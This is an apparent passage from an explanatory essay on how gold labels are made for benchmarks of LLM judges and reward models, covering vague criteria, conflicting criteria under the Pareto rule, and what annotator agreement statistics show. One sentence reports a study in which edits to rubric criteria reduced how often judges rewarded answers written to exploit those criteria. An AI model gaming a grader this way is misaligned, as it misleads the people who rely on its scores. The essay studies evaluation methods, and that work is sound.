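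PrincipleBench, a test that Wang and colleagues built separately, uses narrower criteria, such as whether an answer contains repetitions or irrelevant information, or misses a specific requirement. Annotators can agree on these more easily than on "concise" because they can point to a repeated sentence, for example. They could still disagree about whether a closing summary counts as repetition.

A program that checks a criterion fixes one reading of it in code. For the instruction "use fewer than 50 words", a program that splits text at spaces counts four words in "a well-known, oven-ready loaf", while one that also splits at hyphens counts six. Most answers are far enough from the limit that this doesn't matter, but an answer near the limit can pass one program and fail the other. If the instruction doesn't mention hyphens, both counts are defensible and such an item is underdetermined,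 even though the program gives it the same label every time. If annotators had counted the words instead, their disagreement would have been some evidence of the ambiguity.

Sometimes a program applies a criterion incorrectly. Wang and colleagues point out that programs checking for a correct answer may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours", or 90° when it is 0.5π. If the criterion is that the answer should be correct, these rejections are label errors and will recur whenever an answer uses a different unit from the reference.

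### Would more precise criteria solve the problem?

Authors could write better criteria, and there is evidence that this helps. In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, spelling out what counted as a hallucination brought judges' verdicts closer to people's.

Examples can also help. In Huynh and colleagues' essay experiment, people had scored the essays using the original guidelines, while the judges got an edited version with more context and three sample essays. Kendall's τ measured how similarly people and judges ordered the essays, with 1 meaning identical orderings and about 0 meaning unrelated ones. When GPT-4o scored the ideas in one set of essays, τ rose from 0.47 to 0.55. For Llama-3.1 70B, it stayed at 0.55 on ideas and fell from 0.55 to 0.51 on word choice. Across the study, examples and context tended to raise agreement, while more complex guidelines tended to lower it, so making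 a criterion longer doesn't always make it clearer.

He et al. had a model rewrite five disputed rules to reduce disagreement, then measured the effect with a single judge that applied all 12 interpretive instructions in turn. Average entropy for the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.41 to 0.03, and the other four rules improved almost as much.

Rewriting a rule may change its meaning. One rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version said that it must not "promote or condone" them. (The paper's discussion reverses the two versions, but its list of original rules confirms the order given here.) Readers could disagree about whether a pasta sauce recipe, which doesn't oppose torture, met the old rule, but it clearly meets the new one. Much of the agreement probably came from replacing a requirement to oppose these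 things with a ban on promoting or condoning them, which almost any response satisfies.

Seven people compared the rewritten rules with the originals, and most of them saw no substantial change in this rule. They judged that a simpler rewriting method had substantially changed four of the five rules. For example, it turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include at least one original song or rhyme promoting safety. Judges should find it easy to agree on whether a reply meets that requirement, but it no longer means what the original rule meant.

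More explicit wording doesn't guarantee agreement. Roy and colleagues checked whether criteria had a clear scope and concrete conditions for high and low scores, then rewrote them by adding, for example, limits on when they applied and features that judges should not reward. Their score for how well formed the criteria were rose from 4.21 to 4.39 out of 5, but agreement among three judges hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, went from 0.531 to 0.519. The edits were meant to stop judges from rewarding answers written to exploit the criteria, and they reduced how often this happened from 46% to 36%. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about edits meant to settle a dispute over meaning.

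Specific criteria also cover fewer cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* warns that making principles more specific may leave more pairs of answers where no principle favours either one. For example, if a list of banned words replaces "no jargon", an answer full of obscure terms that aren't on the list passes.

Making a criterion more precise can also change what a benchmark tests. People tell chatbots to "keep it short", and a judge that works for them has to apply that instruction as written. If a benchmark replaces it with "use fewer than 40 words", the labels become reliable, but the benchmark then mostly tests counting. A judge could score 100% and still prefer "Freeze it" to an answer that tells the user when to freeze the bread.

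A benchmark that keeps the brief wording could include only pairs on which every reasonable reading gives the same winner. Its labels would be sound, but it would leave out the pairs that best show whether a judge understands what people mean by "short". It could instead keep those pairs by giving annotators a detailed definition and showing the judge only the brief wording, but the judge would then lose points whenever its reading differed from a definition it never saw.

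That would be fair only if the definition matched what most people mean by the words. Its authors would have to check this, and could do so by asking people who write such instructions to choose between the answers themselves. They would also need to ask why, because someone who asked for a short answer might still pick the longer one for being friendlier.

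## What is the right label when criteria conflict and no trade-off is given?

People can agree on what each criterion means and which answer meets it, and still have no way to tell which answer should win. Pan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B recommends a single option in fewer words. Each answer meets two of the rubric's four criteria.

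| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total for A / total for B | | | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.70 |

Answer A wins under one weighting, and answer B wins by the same margin under the other. The rubric allows both weightings because it lists the criteria without ranking them. Equal weights produce a tie, with each answer scoring 0.50.

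Given these four criteria alone, the right label is "undetermined", because labelling A the winner would only record an annotator's priorities. Benchmark makers can record the pair as undetermined, add a rule that determines the winner, or leave the pair out.

### A test for supported winners

For each criterion k, let x_k be 1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. A weighting w gives each criterion a weight w_k of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. A's lead over B is the weighted difference

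w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where d is the number of criteria. Pan and colleagues call a weighting admissible if the written criteria allow it, and W is the set of all admissible weightings. Then

- A is the supported winner if the smallest value of w·x over W is above 0.
- B is the supported winner if the largest value of w·x over W is below 0.
- Otherwise, neither answer is.

A winner must come out ahead under every weighting that the criteria allow. In the campus example, x = (1, 1, −1, −1), and w·x is 0.40 under weighting 1 and −0.40 under weighting 2, so the pair has no winner. If simple limits such as "at least 0.2" define W, the extreme values of w·x lie at the corners of W, and a computer can find them quickly without trying every weighting.

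When a benchmark's makers say only that every criterion has some positive weight, the right label follows the Pareto rule, under which one answer beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Any other winner depends on the weights.

Long lists of criteria leave many possible conflicts. With five criteria and three possible outcomes for each (A better, B better, equal), there are 3⁵ = 243 patterns. In 62 of them one answer wins under the Pareto rule, in one the answers are equal, and in the remaining 180 the criteria conflict. For d criteria, the number of conflicting patterns is

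3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1

This gives 2 of 9 patterns for two criteria and 57,002 of 59,049 (97%) for ten.

Criteria conflict less often in real pairs than a count of the possible patterns suggests, probably because an answer that is better in one respect tends to be better in others. In the HUMAINE dataset, people compared chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction and trustworthiness. Only 30 of the 81 possible patterns of wins, losses and ties have a Pareto winner, meaning one side is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. But Pan and colleagues found a Pareto winner in 78% of 30,425 comparisons.

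### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges notice when the criteria don't decide a pair. It uses simple synthetic tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program writes four answers to each of 700 tasks and controls which of five criteria each answer meets: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. This gives six pairs per task, or 4,200 in total. One answer wins under the Pareto rule in 2,566 pairs, the two answers are equal in 289, and the criteria conflict in 1,345.

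In one example of conflicting criteria, the question is whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers give 66. One includes both required supporting facts but exceeds the nine-word limit, while the other stays within the limit but omits one of the facts.

In the main experiment, each judge received a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, so it did not have to read the answers. It also received the Pareto rule and an instruction not to add weights, priorities or majority votes. It could reply "A", "B", "equal" or "underdetermined". Six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, running without step-by-step reasoning, got all 2,855 pairs without conflicting criteria right. On the 1,345 pairs with conflicts, GLM-4-9B named an unsupported winner 81% of the time, and the other five models did so 9% to 26% of the time.

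The experimenters then swapped A and B. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same answer in both orders, and it was always the one that was better on more criteria. The judges behaved as if taking a majority vote of the criteria, which their instructions had forbidden. Most of their other unsupported choices depended on the order.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three models judged all 180 conflicting patterns in both orders, with three formats and three random seeds, giving 9,720 verdicts. They named a winner 2,075 times with reasoning off and twice with reasoning on. The judge overlooked a criterion in one of those two errors, and in the other it noticed a four-to-one conflict but sided with the majority.

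A judge that reasons well can still lack the information to decide. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, the full text of the answers for 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the Pareto rule in its prompt, it never named a winner in the 400 trials. When the prompt didn't specify the trade-offs, it named one in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all 400) it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. Misreading explains few of the 176 verdicts, since the model had scored all five criteria correctly in 153 of them. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

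Choosing a winner is a reasonable response to an open question, and a user who asks which answer is better probably wants one. But someone reading the verdict can't tell that it rests on an extra assumption, and the same is true of a bare gold label.

Few people would give a word limit the same importance as a correct answer, and common-sense judgments like this can settle some of the conflicts. In Pan and colleagues' data, assuming that correctness weighs at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as each remaining criterion, settles 496 of the 1,345 conflicts. For example, an answer that is correct and complete then beats one whose only advantage is concision. But a pair in which one answer is correct and the other is concise remains open, because the assumption still allows equal weights. To settle it, a benchmark would have to specify that correctness counts for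 more.

The judges in the main experiment couldn't use common sense, because their prompt contained neither the names of the criteria nor the answers. In an ordinary benchmark, a judge that puts correctness first may be reading the criteria as their author meant them, so it would be harsh to call its verdict unsupported.

TradeoffBench, a benchmark from a recent preprint, uses synthetic tasks with deliberately constructed conflicts, so these percentages don't show how often judges go wrong in ordinary use. A judge must also score the responses on each criterion before it can combine those scores into a verdict. On 23 real pairs where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid verdicts with the Pareto rule in its prompt. In all 16, it followed the rule but scored the criteria differently from the people.

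### Keeping only the pairs that need no weighing

Wen and colleagues used the Pareto rule to make the labels for IF-RewardBench, which has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. For every instruction, one model wrote eight answers, so that differences in writing style between models wouldn't affect the comparison. The labels came from a three-step process:

1. Two annotators and an inspector decided whether each answer met each constraint, with the inspector reviewing every disagreement and about a third of the other verdicts. Where a source benchmark supplied a checking program, the program did this instead.
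2. A pair became a candidate if one answer met every constraint that the other met, plus at least one more.
3. Two annotators checked each candidate pair again and kept it only if both found the preference correct and unambiguous. This retained 71.2%.

Preferring the answer that meets more constraints can give the wrong label, because some constraints may matter more than others. Suppose an instruction has five constraints. One answer meets all but the word limit, and another meets only the word limit, the format and the tone. Counting favors the first answer, 4 to 3, but a user who needs the text to fit on a product label would prefer the second. The Pareto rule excludes this pair because each answer meets a constraint the other misses. If the second answer had met only the format and the tone, the first would have won under any positive weights.

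The last step catches problems that yes-or-no verdicts can miss. If the word limit is 50, answers of 55 and 120 words both fail, but the 120-word answer can still win by meeting one more constraint. The annotators removed pairs like this, where both answers broke the same constraint but the loser broke it less badly. They also removed pairs where the loser was better in a way the instruction didn't mention, such as writing quality. In effect, they extended the Pareto rule to criteria outside the checklist.

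Wen and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 between two people who judged the same answers independently in the first round of annotation. The kappa of 0.87 they report for the later check measures agreement between the checkers' verdicts and the final labels, and the checkers could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them. The rise therefore doesn't show that independent readers would now agree more often.

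A new group of people then judged the answers constraint by constraint. Wen and colleagues ranked the answers by the share of constraints met and compared the ranking with the gold preferences using Kendall's τ. People scored 0.755 and the best model tested, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.609. If the rankings had no ties, about 88% and 80% of pairs would be in the same order as in the gold preferences.

People may score below 1 because a Pareto winner can depend on a single constraint. If one answer meets four constraints and the other meets three of the same four, a new reader who thinks the first answer fails the fourth constraint will score the two equally. The human score is therefore a better standard for judges than 1. It also suggests that careful filtering hasn't removed every doubtful verdict, although some of the shortfall must come from human mistakes.

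With these cleaner labels, the benchmark no longer tests how a judge weighs constraints against each other. A judge could check every constraint perfectly but give a 50-word limit 96% of the weight and four other constraints 1% each. It would still get every IF-RewardBench pair with these five constraints right, because the Pareto winner scores higher under any positive weights. Outside the benchmark, the same judge would prefer a 49-word answer that meets none of the other constraints to a 51-word answer that meets all four.

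Eight answers make 28 pairs, so the 842 instructions started with about 23,600 pairs, and filtering left 9,145 (39%) as gold preferences. The removed pairs include those whose answers met exactly the same constraints, those whose constraints conflicted, and those that failed the second check. Wen and colleagues don't report how many pairs had conflicts, so we can't tell how much weighing of constraints the benchmark leaves out.

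They also found that IF-RewardBench scores predicted how well a judge could choose the best of eight new answers, more closely than scores on older benchmarks did. But they measured the chosen answer's quality by the share of constraints it met, which gives every constraint equal weight. So this result doesn't show that the benchmark predicts performance when some constraints matter more than others.

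### Publishing the weights

If a benchmark's makers want to keep the conflicts, they can publish a trade-off as part of the criterion. In the campus example, they could say that naming options and mentioning cost count twice as much as the other two criteria. A then wins by 4 points to 2, and a judge that prefers B has made a mistake.

A range of weights can be enough to determine the label. For HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues tried a rule under which each of the four criteria weighs between 0.20 and 0.40. If A is better on three criteria and B on one, A's lead is smallest when B's criterion weighs 0.40 and the others weigh 0.20 each. A still leads by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so it is the supported winner. If A is better on two, B on one and they are equal on the fourth, A's smallest lead is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, so the pair stays undetermined.

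Weight limits can also reflect particular concern for one criterion. In another version of the rule, the trust, ethics and safety criterion could weigh up to 0.55 and each of the others up to 0.40, with a minimum of 0.10 for every criterion. An answer better on everything except safety then had a worst case of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so it no longer won. As a result, 238 of the 756 three-to-one pairs became "undetermined" again.

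HUMAINE also records which chatbot each person preferred overall, so these labels can be checked against people's choices. Excluding ties, people preferred the other answer in 0.9% of cases with a Pareto winner and in 3.9% of cases where the 0.20–0.40 limits produced an extra winner. The labels from declared weights were therefore less reliable, but they still usually matched people's choices. This also suggests that judges that side with a lopsided majority of criteria will often agree with people, even if nothing in the rubric supports the verdict.

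Pan and colleagues got worse results on another dataset, MultiPref, when they inferred each person's weights from a few of that person's earlier choices. These weights decided 106 more pairs on which the person had a preference, and 16 of those decisions (15%) were wrong. For two of the 80 people, no weighting fitted all their earlier choices, so fixed weights may not describe how some people decide.

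Some trade-offs are priorities rather than weights. In LLMBar's Constraint set, the judge is instructed to put the added rule before the quality of the response. IF-RewardBench also has a priority. Some of its instructions include a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) that conflicts with the user's request, and the labels favour the answer that obeys the system prompt. On items from one source where such conflicts are frequent, 14 of 16 judges had a negative Kendall's τ when they compared answers without a checklist, which is worse than guessing. They tended to prefer the answer that obeyed the user.

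Ranking system prompts above user instructions gives these items a definite label, but a judge has to know the ranking. Developers commonly use it, and a model that grades answers for them should probably follow it. A judge that hasn't learned it could read both sets of instructions correctly and still score badly. Stating the ranking in every prompt would distinguish judges that don't know it from judges that misread the instructions.

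Published weights, like more precise criteria, change what a benchmark tests, because the judge has to apply a stated trade-off instead of guessing a sensible one.

### Allowing "tie" or "undetermined"

Labels for pairs without a winner need to distinguish answers that meet exactly the same criteria, which no change in the weights will separate, from answers like those in the campus example, where a change in the weights produces a winner. A benchmark that labels both pairs "tie" gives full marks to a judge that treats the campus answers as equally good, although the rubric supports neither a winner nor a tie there.

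TradeoffBench shows how much the available labels and the wording of the prompt matter. The table gives the share of conflicts on which each judge named a winner, out of the 849 that the assumption about correctness and completeness did not resolve.

| Judge | Text, no rule, "tie" allowed | Text and rule, "tie" allowed | Criterion verdicts and rule, "tie" allowed | Criterion verdicts and rule, "equal" and "underdetermined" allowed |
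|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 49% | 31% | 22% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 99% | 56% | 36% | 14% |
| Phi-4-14B | 100% | 71% | 37% | 19% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 97% | 36% | 23% | 14% |
| GLM-4-9B | 100% | 99% | 72% | 78% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 98% | 40% | 36% | 11% |

With "tie" allowed but no rule in the prompt, the judges named a winner on at least 97% of the conflicts, although they correctly answered "tie" for nearly all the equal pairs. This didn't violate the prompt, which only asked which answer was better overall. Human annotators with a "tie" button might do the same, so a benchmark can't assume that the criteria support a winner just because a pair isn't labeled "tie".

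Stating the rule improved the judges' results on conflicts, but when they saw the full text, they also got between a quarter and a half of the clear Pareto winners wrong. Some of that improvement may therefore come from a general reluctance to name a winner. When the judges saw only the criterion verdicts, replacing "tie" with separate labels reduced unsupported winners for five of the six models. With the full text, the effects were mixed, and Qwen3-8B went from naming a winner on 49% of the conflicts to naming one on all of them.

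A benchmark that accepts "undetermined" as a label also has to include enough pairs with clear winners. If half of its items are conflicts, a judge that always answers "undetermined" scores 50%.

Reward models also cannot answer "undetermined", because they give each answer a number. Exactly equal scores are rare, so someone has to choose a cutoff below which a difference counts as a tie. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice in its 102-item Ties set. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model gets credit if every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and further credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

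Suppose a reward model gives two correct answers, "red" and "green", scores of 4.0 and 3.5, and a wrong answer, "brown", a score of 1.0. The gap between the lower-scoring correct answer and the wrong one is 2.5, and the spread between the correct answers is 0.5, so the model earns both kinds of credit. If the scores are 6, 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the spread is 4. The model still ranks the answers correctly, but it scores red further above green than it scores green above brown.

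The Ties set tests how a reward model treats answers that are equally good by one criterion, so it has no conflicts like the one in the campus example. Conflicts arise in the same benchmark's PreciseIF set, where an answer can meet the added constraint and still be a poor reply. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear whether meeting the constraint or giving a good reply matters more. So they took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, to keep the quality roughly equal, and removed constraints that would ruin any reply, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

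This reduces conflicts but doesn't rule them out, because one model can write both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. The items that Land and Bikel flagged, in which the losing answer did more of what the user wanted, look like remaining conflicts.

The PreciseIF subset of RewardBench 2 has no label for cases where the criteria conflict. When a language model rates the four answers separately on a scale from 1 to 10, it gets half a point if the gold answer ties with one other for the top rating, and a quarter if all four tie. A random choice among the tied answers would score the same on average, so this makes sense if one of them really is better. But if the constraint favours one answer and the quality of the reply favours another, rating the two equally may be the judge's most accurate response, and it still loses half a point.

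## What does agreement between annotators show about a gold label?

Benchmark papers usually support their labels by reporting how often the annotators agreed. These figures, like LLMBar's test, are better for finding ambiguous items than wrong labels, because annotators can all make the same mistake. Seeing a proposed label can also lead them all to the same answer.

### Agreement rate and kappa

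The agreement rate is the share of answers on which two annotators give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither annotator reads the answers. If each approves 90% of answers at random, they will both approve 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If one annotator approves a share a of the items and the other a share b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). For the two random annotators, p_o and p_e are both 0.82, so kappa is 0.

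Agreement expected by chance rises as one verdict becomes more common, so the same agreement rate can give very different kappas. The table shows kappa for two annotators who agree on 89% of items, at different approval rates.

| Share each annotator approves | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| 70% | 58.0% | 0.74 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.57 |
| 94% | 88.7% | 0.02 |

Careful annotators can have a kappa near 0. If every item in a batch is sound and two annotators each independently reject 6% of them by mistake, they will agree on about 89% of the items and have a kappa of about 0. Because the batch contains no bad items, it can't show whether the annotators can tell good items from bad ones. LLMBar's 94% agreement is easier to interpret because its annotators chose between two answers. If each position won about half the time, that rate corresponds to a kappa of about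 0.88.

Fleiss's kappa, the version for three or more annotators, uses the same formula, but p_o is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over items. A 2–1 split counts as one agreeing pair out of three. Chance agreement comes from how often the whole group uses each verdict. Wang and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa to check the principles in their training data, which a model had extracted from people's written feedback. Three volunteers judged whether 126 of these principles were extracted faithfully. The majority approved 88.9% of them, but kappa was only 0.447. Both figures can plausibly hold together. If 85% of the individual verdicts were approvals, a kappa of 0.447 would mean that two volunteers agreed about 86% of the time.

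### Approving a ranking that someone else proposed

RABench's human check raises the same problem. Two annotators approved or rejected rankings produced by a panel of models. Yu and colleagues report that the annotators agreed on 89% of the rankings, with a kappa of 0.57. The benchmark includes only the rankings that both approved.

Rearranging the kappa formula gives the chance agreement:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.89 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.74

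That fits two annotators who each approved about 85% of the rankings. If their approval rates were equal, both approved about 79.5%, both rejected 9.5%, and they split on the remaining 11%. The 1,002 rankings that both approved would then have come from about 1,260 proposals. When one annotator rejected a ranking, the other would also have rejected it only 63% of the time (9.5 out of 15). The two agreed on most approvals but much less on which rankings were faulty, which is what the check was meant to find.

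These figures can't show how many faulty rankings got through. All three invented cases below produce about 89% agreement and a kappa of about 0.57.

| | Careful annotators | Lenient annotators who miss faults independently | Lenient annotators who often miss the same faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rankings among the proposals | 10% | 24% | 30% |
| Chance that an annotator approves a faulty one | 6% | 37% | 50% |
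| Chance that an annotator rejects a sound one | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Faulty rankings among those kept | under 0.1% | 4% | 12% |

In the last case, about 120 of the 1,002 rankings would be faulty. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the reported agreement doesn't rule it out.

Agreement would have been much stronger evidence if the annotators had ranked the answers blind instead of checking a finished ranking. RABench's rankings contain about 32 pairs on average, which means eight or nine answers each. Eight answers can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so two people who independently arrive at the same order have almost certainly not done so by chance. But two people who approve most of the rankings they check will agree by chance most of the time. They can also overlook a wrong order in the middle of a ranking if the top and bottom answers look sensible.

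A proposed label also influences the person checking it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured it in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, using grammatical labels for 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student labeled the grammar from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more students corrected the output of two different parsers, which are programs that analyze grammar. The reviewers didn't know the source of the labels they were correcting.

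| Gold labels made by | Parser 1's score | Parser 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling from scratch, then review | 82% | 82% |
| Correcting parser 1's output | 89% | 85% |
| Correcting parser 2's output | 84% | 88% |

Annotators working from scratch disagreed with parser 1 on about 18% of words, while those correcting its output changed only 11%. A fifth student, who compared the versions without knowing their origin, preferred the from-scratch labels in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. The students were trained annotators with months of experience, and their form required them to mark their approval of each word.

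One result is more encouraging for RABench. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, the fifth student preferred the from-scratch label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed it, that fell to 52% to 58%. RABench's proposals had the support of several models, so a reviewer who approves one too readily may do less harm.

Anchoring also appears in tasks with more subjective answers than grammar. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave crowdworkers labels suggested by a language model for tasks with several plausible answers. The crowdworkers adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels, and felt more confident but did not work faster. Language models scored higher when graded against these labels.

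Suggestions can also raise agreement. In one of the two fields studied in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), annotators who saw suggestions agreed with each other more than those who didn't, which the paper treats as a possible sign of bias. But in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students labelling German tweets about Covid corrected many of a model's errors and seemed fairly resistant to bad suggestions.

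Effort may also influence reviewers, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) hypothesizes that they correct less when a correction takes more work. RABench's annotators only had to reject a bad ranking, not repair it, which should have reduced this effect. But approving one was still quicker than finding the flaw in a list of nine answers. Blind labelling has a drawback too, because people take much longer when they aren't shown a proposed answer, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found for image labels.

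### What a unanimity filter does

PrincipleBench, which a team at NVIDIA released in September 2025, takes its gold labels from verdicts annotators had already given, instead of starting from a proposed verdict. The annotators had answered seven yes-or-no questions about each answer while building an earlier dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference. The public version of that dataset leaves these verdicts out, but Wang and colleagues obtained them for the part that nobody had used for training. Among the unanimous verdicts, they looked for pairs in which one answer passed a criterion and the other failed it, and they labeled the passing answer the winner.

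The annotators and the judges worked from different wordings. The item counts in this table are calculated from the percentage scores for each criterion, and they add up to the reported total of 487.

| Annotators' question: does the answer… | Principle for the judge | Items |
|---|---|---|
| miss a specific requirement in the prompt? | adherence to prompt requirements | 150 |
| contain incorrect information? | accuracy of facts | 94 |
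| leave out key information? | completeness of essential information | 89 |
| contain irrelevant information? | alignment with prompt | 59 |
| contain repetitions? | avoidance of repetition | 39 |
| contain awkward phrasing or a formatting issue? | clarity of expression | 32 |
| fail to follow the prompt's language? | language compliance | 24 |

Most of the rewordings are harmless, but "clarity of expression" is doubtful because an answer can be free of awkward phrases and still be hard to follow. A judge could reasonably find a clumsy but well-explained answer clearer than a smooth one that skips a step, and be marked wrong. The three annotators agreed about awkward phrasing, so their agreement doesn't support a label for clarity. The counts are also small, so a single item moves the language score by about four points.

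Unanimity does remove a lot of random error. Suppose each annotator gives the wrong verdict with probability r, independently of the others. If n annotators agree, the chance that they are all wrong is

rⁿ / (rⁿ + (1 − r)ⁿ)

If three annotators are each independently wrong on 20% of verdicts, all three are right on 51.2% and all three are wrong on 0.8%. About 1.5% of the unanimous verdicts (0.8 / 52) are therefore wrong. A majority vote of the same annotators would be wrong on 10.4% of all verdicts. Requiring unanimity discards 48% of the verdicts.

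The 1.5% applies to single verdicts, but a PrincipleBench item needs two, one for each answer, and the benchmark keeps only pairs whose verdicts differ. This selection can raise the error rate. Suppose only 10% of pairs really differ on some criterion, for example because most answers contain no repetition. With the same 20% error rate, 2.6% of all pairs would pass the filter because they really differ, and 0.7% would pass because one of two equally good (or equally bad) answers got a wrong unanimous verdict. About 22% of the surviving items would then have no real winner. That share would fall to 3% if half of all pairs really differed, or to about 2% if only 10% differed but the annotators were wrong just 10% of the time. PrincipleBench's annotators may well have been that accurate, since its questions are fairly concrete. But estimating the actual share requires the number of pairs before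 filtering, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

The formula also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose a user asks how long goldfish remember things and the answer says months, which is correct. Three annotators who believe in the three-second memory will all mark it as incorrect information, unless one of them looks it up. If all annotators make the same mistake on 5% of verdicts, and otherwise err independently 20% of the time as before, then 10.6% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. The filter nearly doubles the proportion of shared mistakes, because they always pass while almost half of the other verdicts don't. Requiring five annotators to agree instead of three would remove more of the individual mistakes, but it would raise the share of wrong labels to 13.9%, because more correct verdicts would also be removed while every shared mistake would still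 pass.

### Agreement that comes from the filter

If annotations are filtered for agreement before kappa is calculated, the kappa partly reflects the filter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 40,476 preference pairs. Three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three scores that agreed most with each other and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. After this filtering, the weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.89.

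Keeping only the three annotations that agree most can produce high agreement on its own. If five people answered yes or no by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so this rule would give 100% agreement on every item. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3-Preference because it uses a six-point scale and some pairs had only three annotators. Wang and colleagues credit the high kappa of 0.89 partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. That kappa measures how consistent the published scores are, but it is weak evidence of how often annotators agreed before the filter.

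*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, a predecessor of that dataset, when the annotations its makers removed are included. The published preference data for HelpSteer2 has a kappa of 0.878. Removing those annotations probably explains a good part of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because annotators rated each answer separately in one case and compared the two directly in the other.

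### Which items the filter removes

When annotators disagree on an item, the criterion may not determine its label, or the item may have a right answer that one annotator missed. Keeping only unanimous items removes both kinds, and the items that remain are easier than the cases a judge will be used on.

Suppose three annotators each judge 1,000 cases. On the 600 clear cases, each annotator has a 95% chance of giving the usual verdict, and on the 400 borderline cases, a 60% chance. All three would agree on about 514 clear cases and 112 borderline ones, so keeping only the unanimous cases raises the share of clear cases from 60% to 82%. A judge that matches the label on 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones would score 81% on the full set and 89% on the filtered set. The best reward model on PrincipleBench scored 91.6%, which is good evidence that it can recognize a clear failure.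 Its score on answers that are a bit repetitive, or that leave out something arguably important, could be much lower.

Leaving the split items in would cause a different problem. *Beyond correlation* (2024) sorted items by how much people agreed on them. Model judges seemed to match people better than people matched each other on items where people mostly disagreed, but they did much worse than people on items with near-perfect human agreement.

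If two people give opposite verdicts on an item, their agreement is zero, but any third verdict must match one of them. A coin toss would therefore agree with people half the time on such an item, more often than the two people agree with each other. A benchmark with many disputed items can make a poor judge look as reliable as a person, so it makes sense to test on items that people agree on and to avoid reporting the result as the judge's general reliability.

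### Mistakes and differences of view

Discarding a split verdict makes more sense if an annotator made a mistake than if the annotators want different things, because in the second case the split is a fact about the item. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined which cause was more common in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs. Each got four verdicts, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers (*ResponseRank*, 2025).

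In 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, annotators preferred different answers, not counting cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. The researchers built a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 such pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled the causes in 50 new pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
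|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request allows more than one interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The remaining four causes concern refusals, where annotators might disagree about whether or how a chatbot should decline. Pairs in which both responses refused but in different words accounted for 20% of the MultiPref cases. In one typical disagreement about length, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses style and personal taste in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

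Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than annotator error. The evidence supports this for the datasets they studied, but leaves some doubt. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Errors in the answers were also a factor in up to a quarter of the cases, and an annotator who missed a false statement made a mistake rather than expressing a preference.

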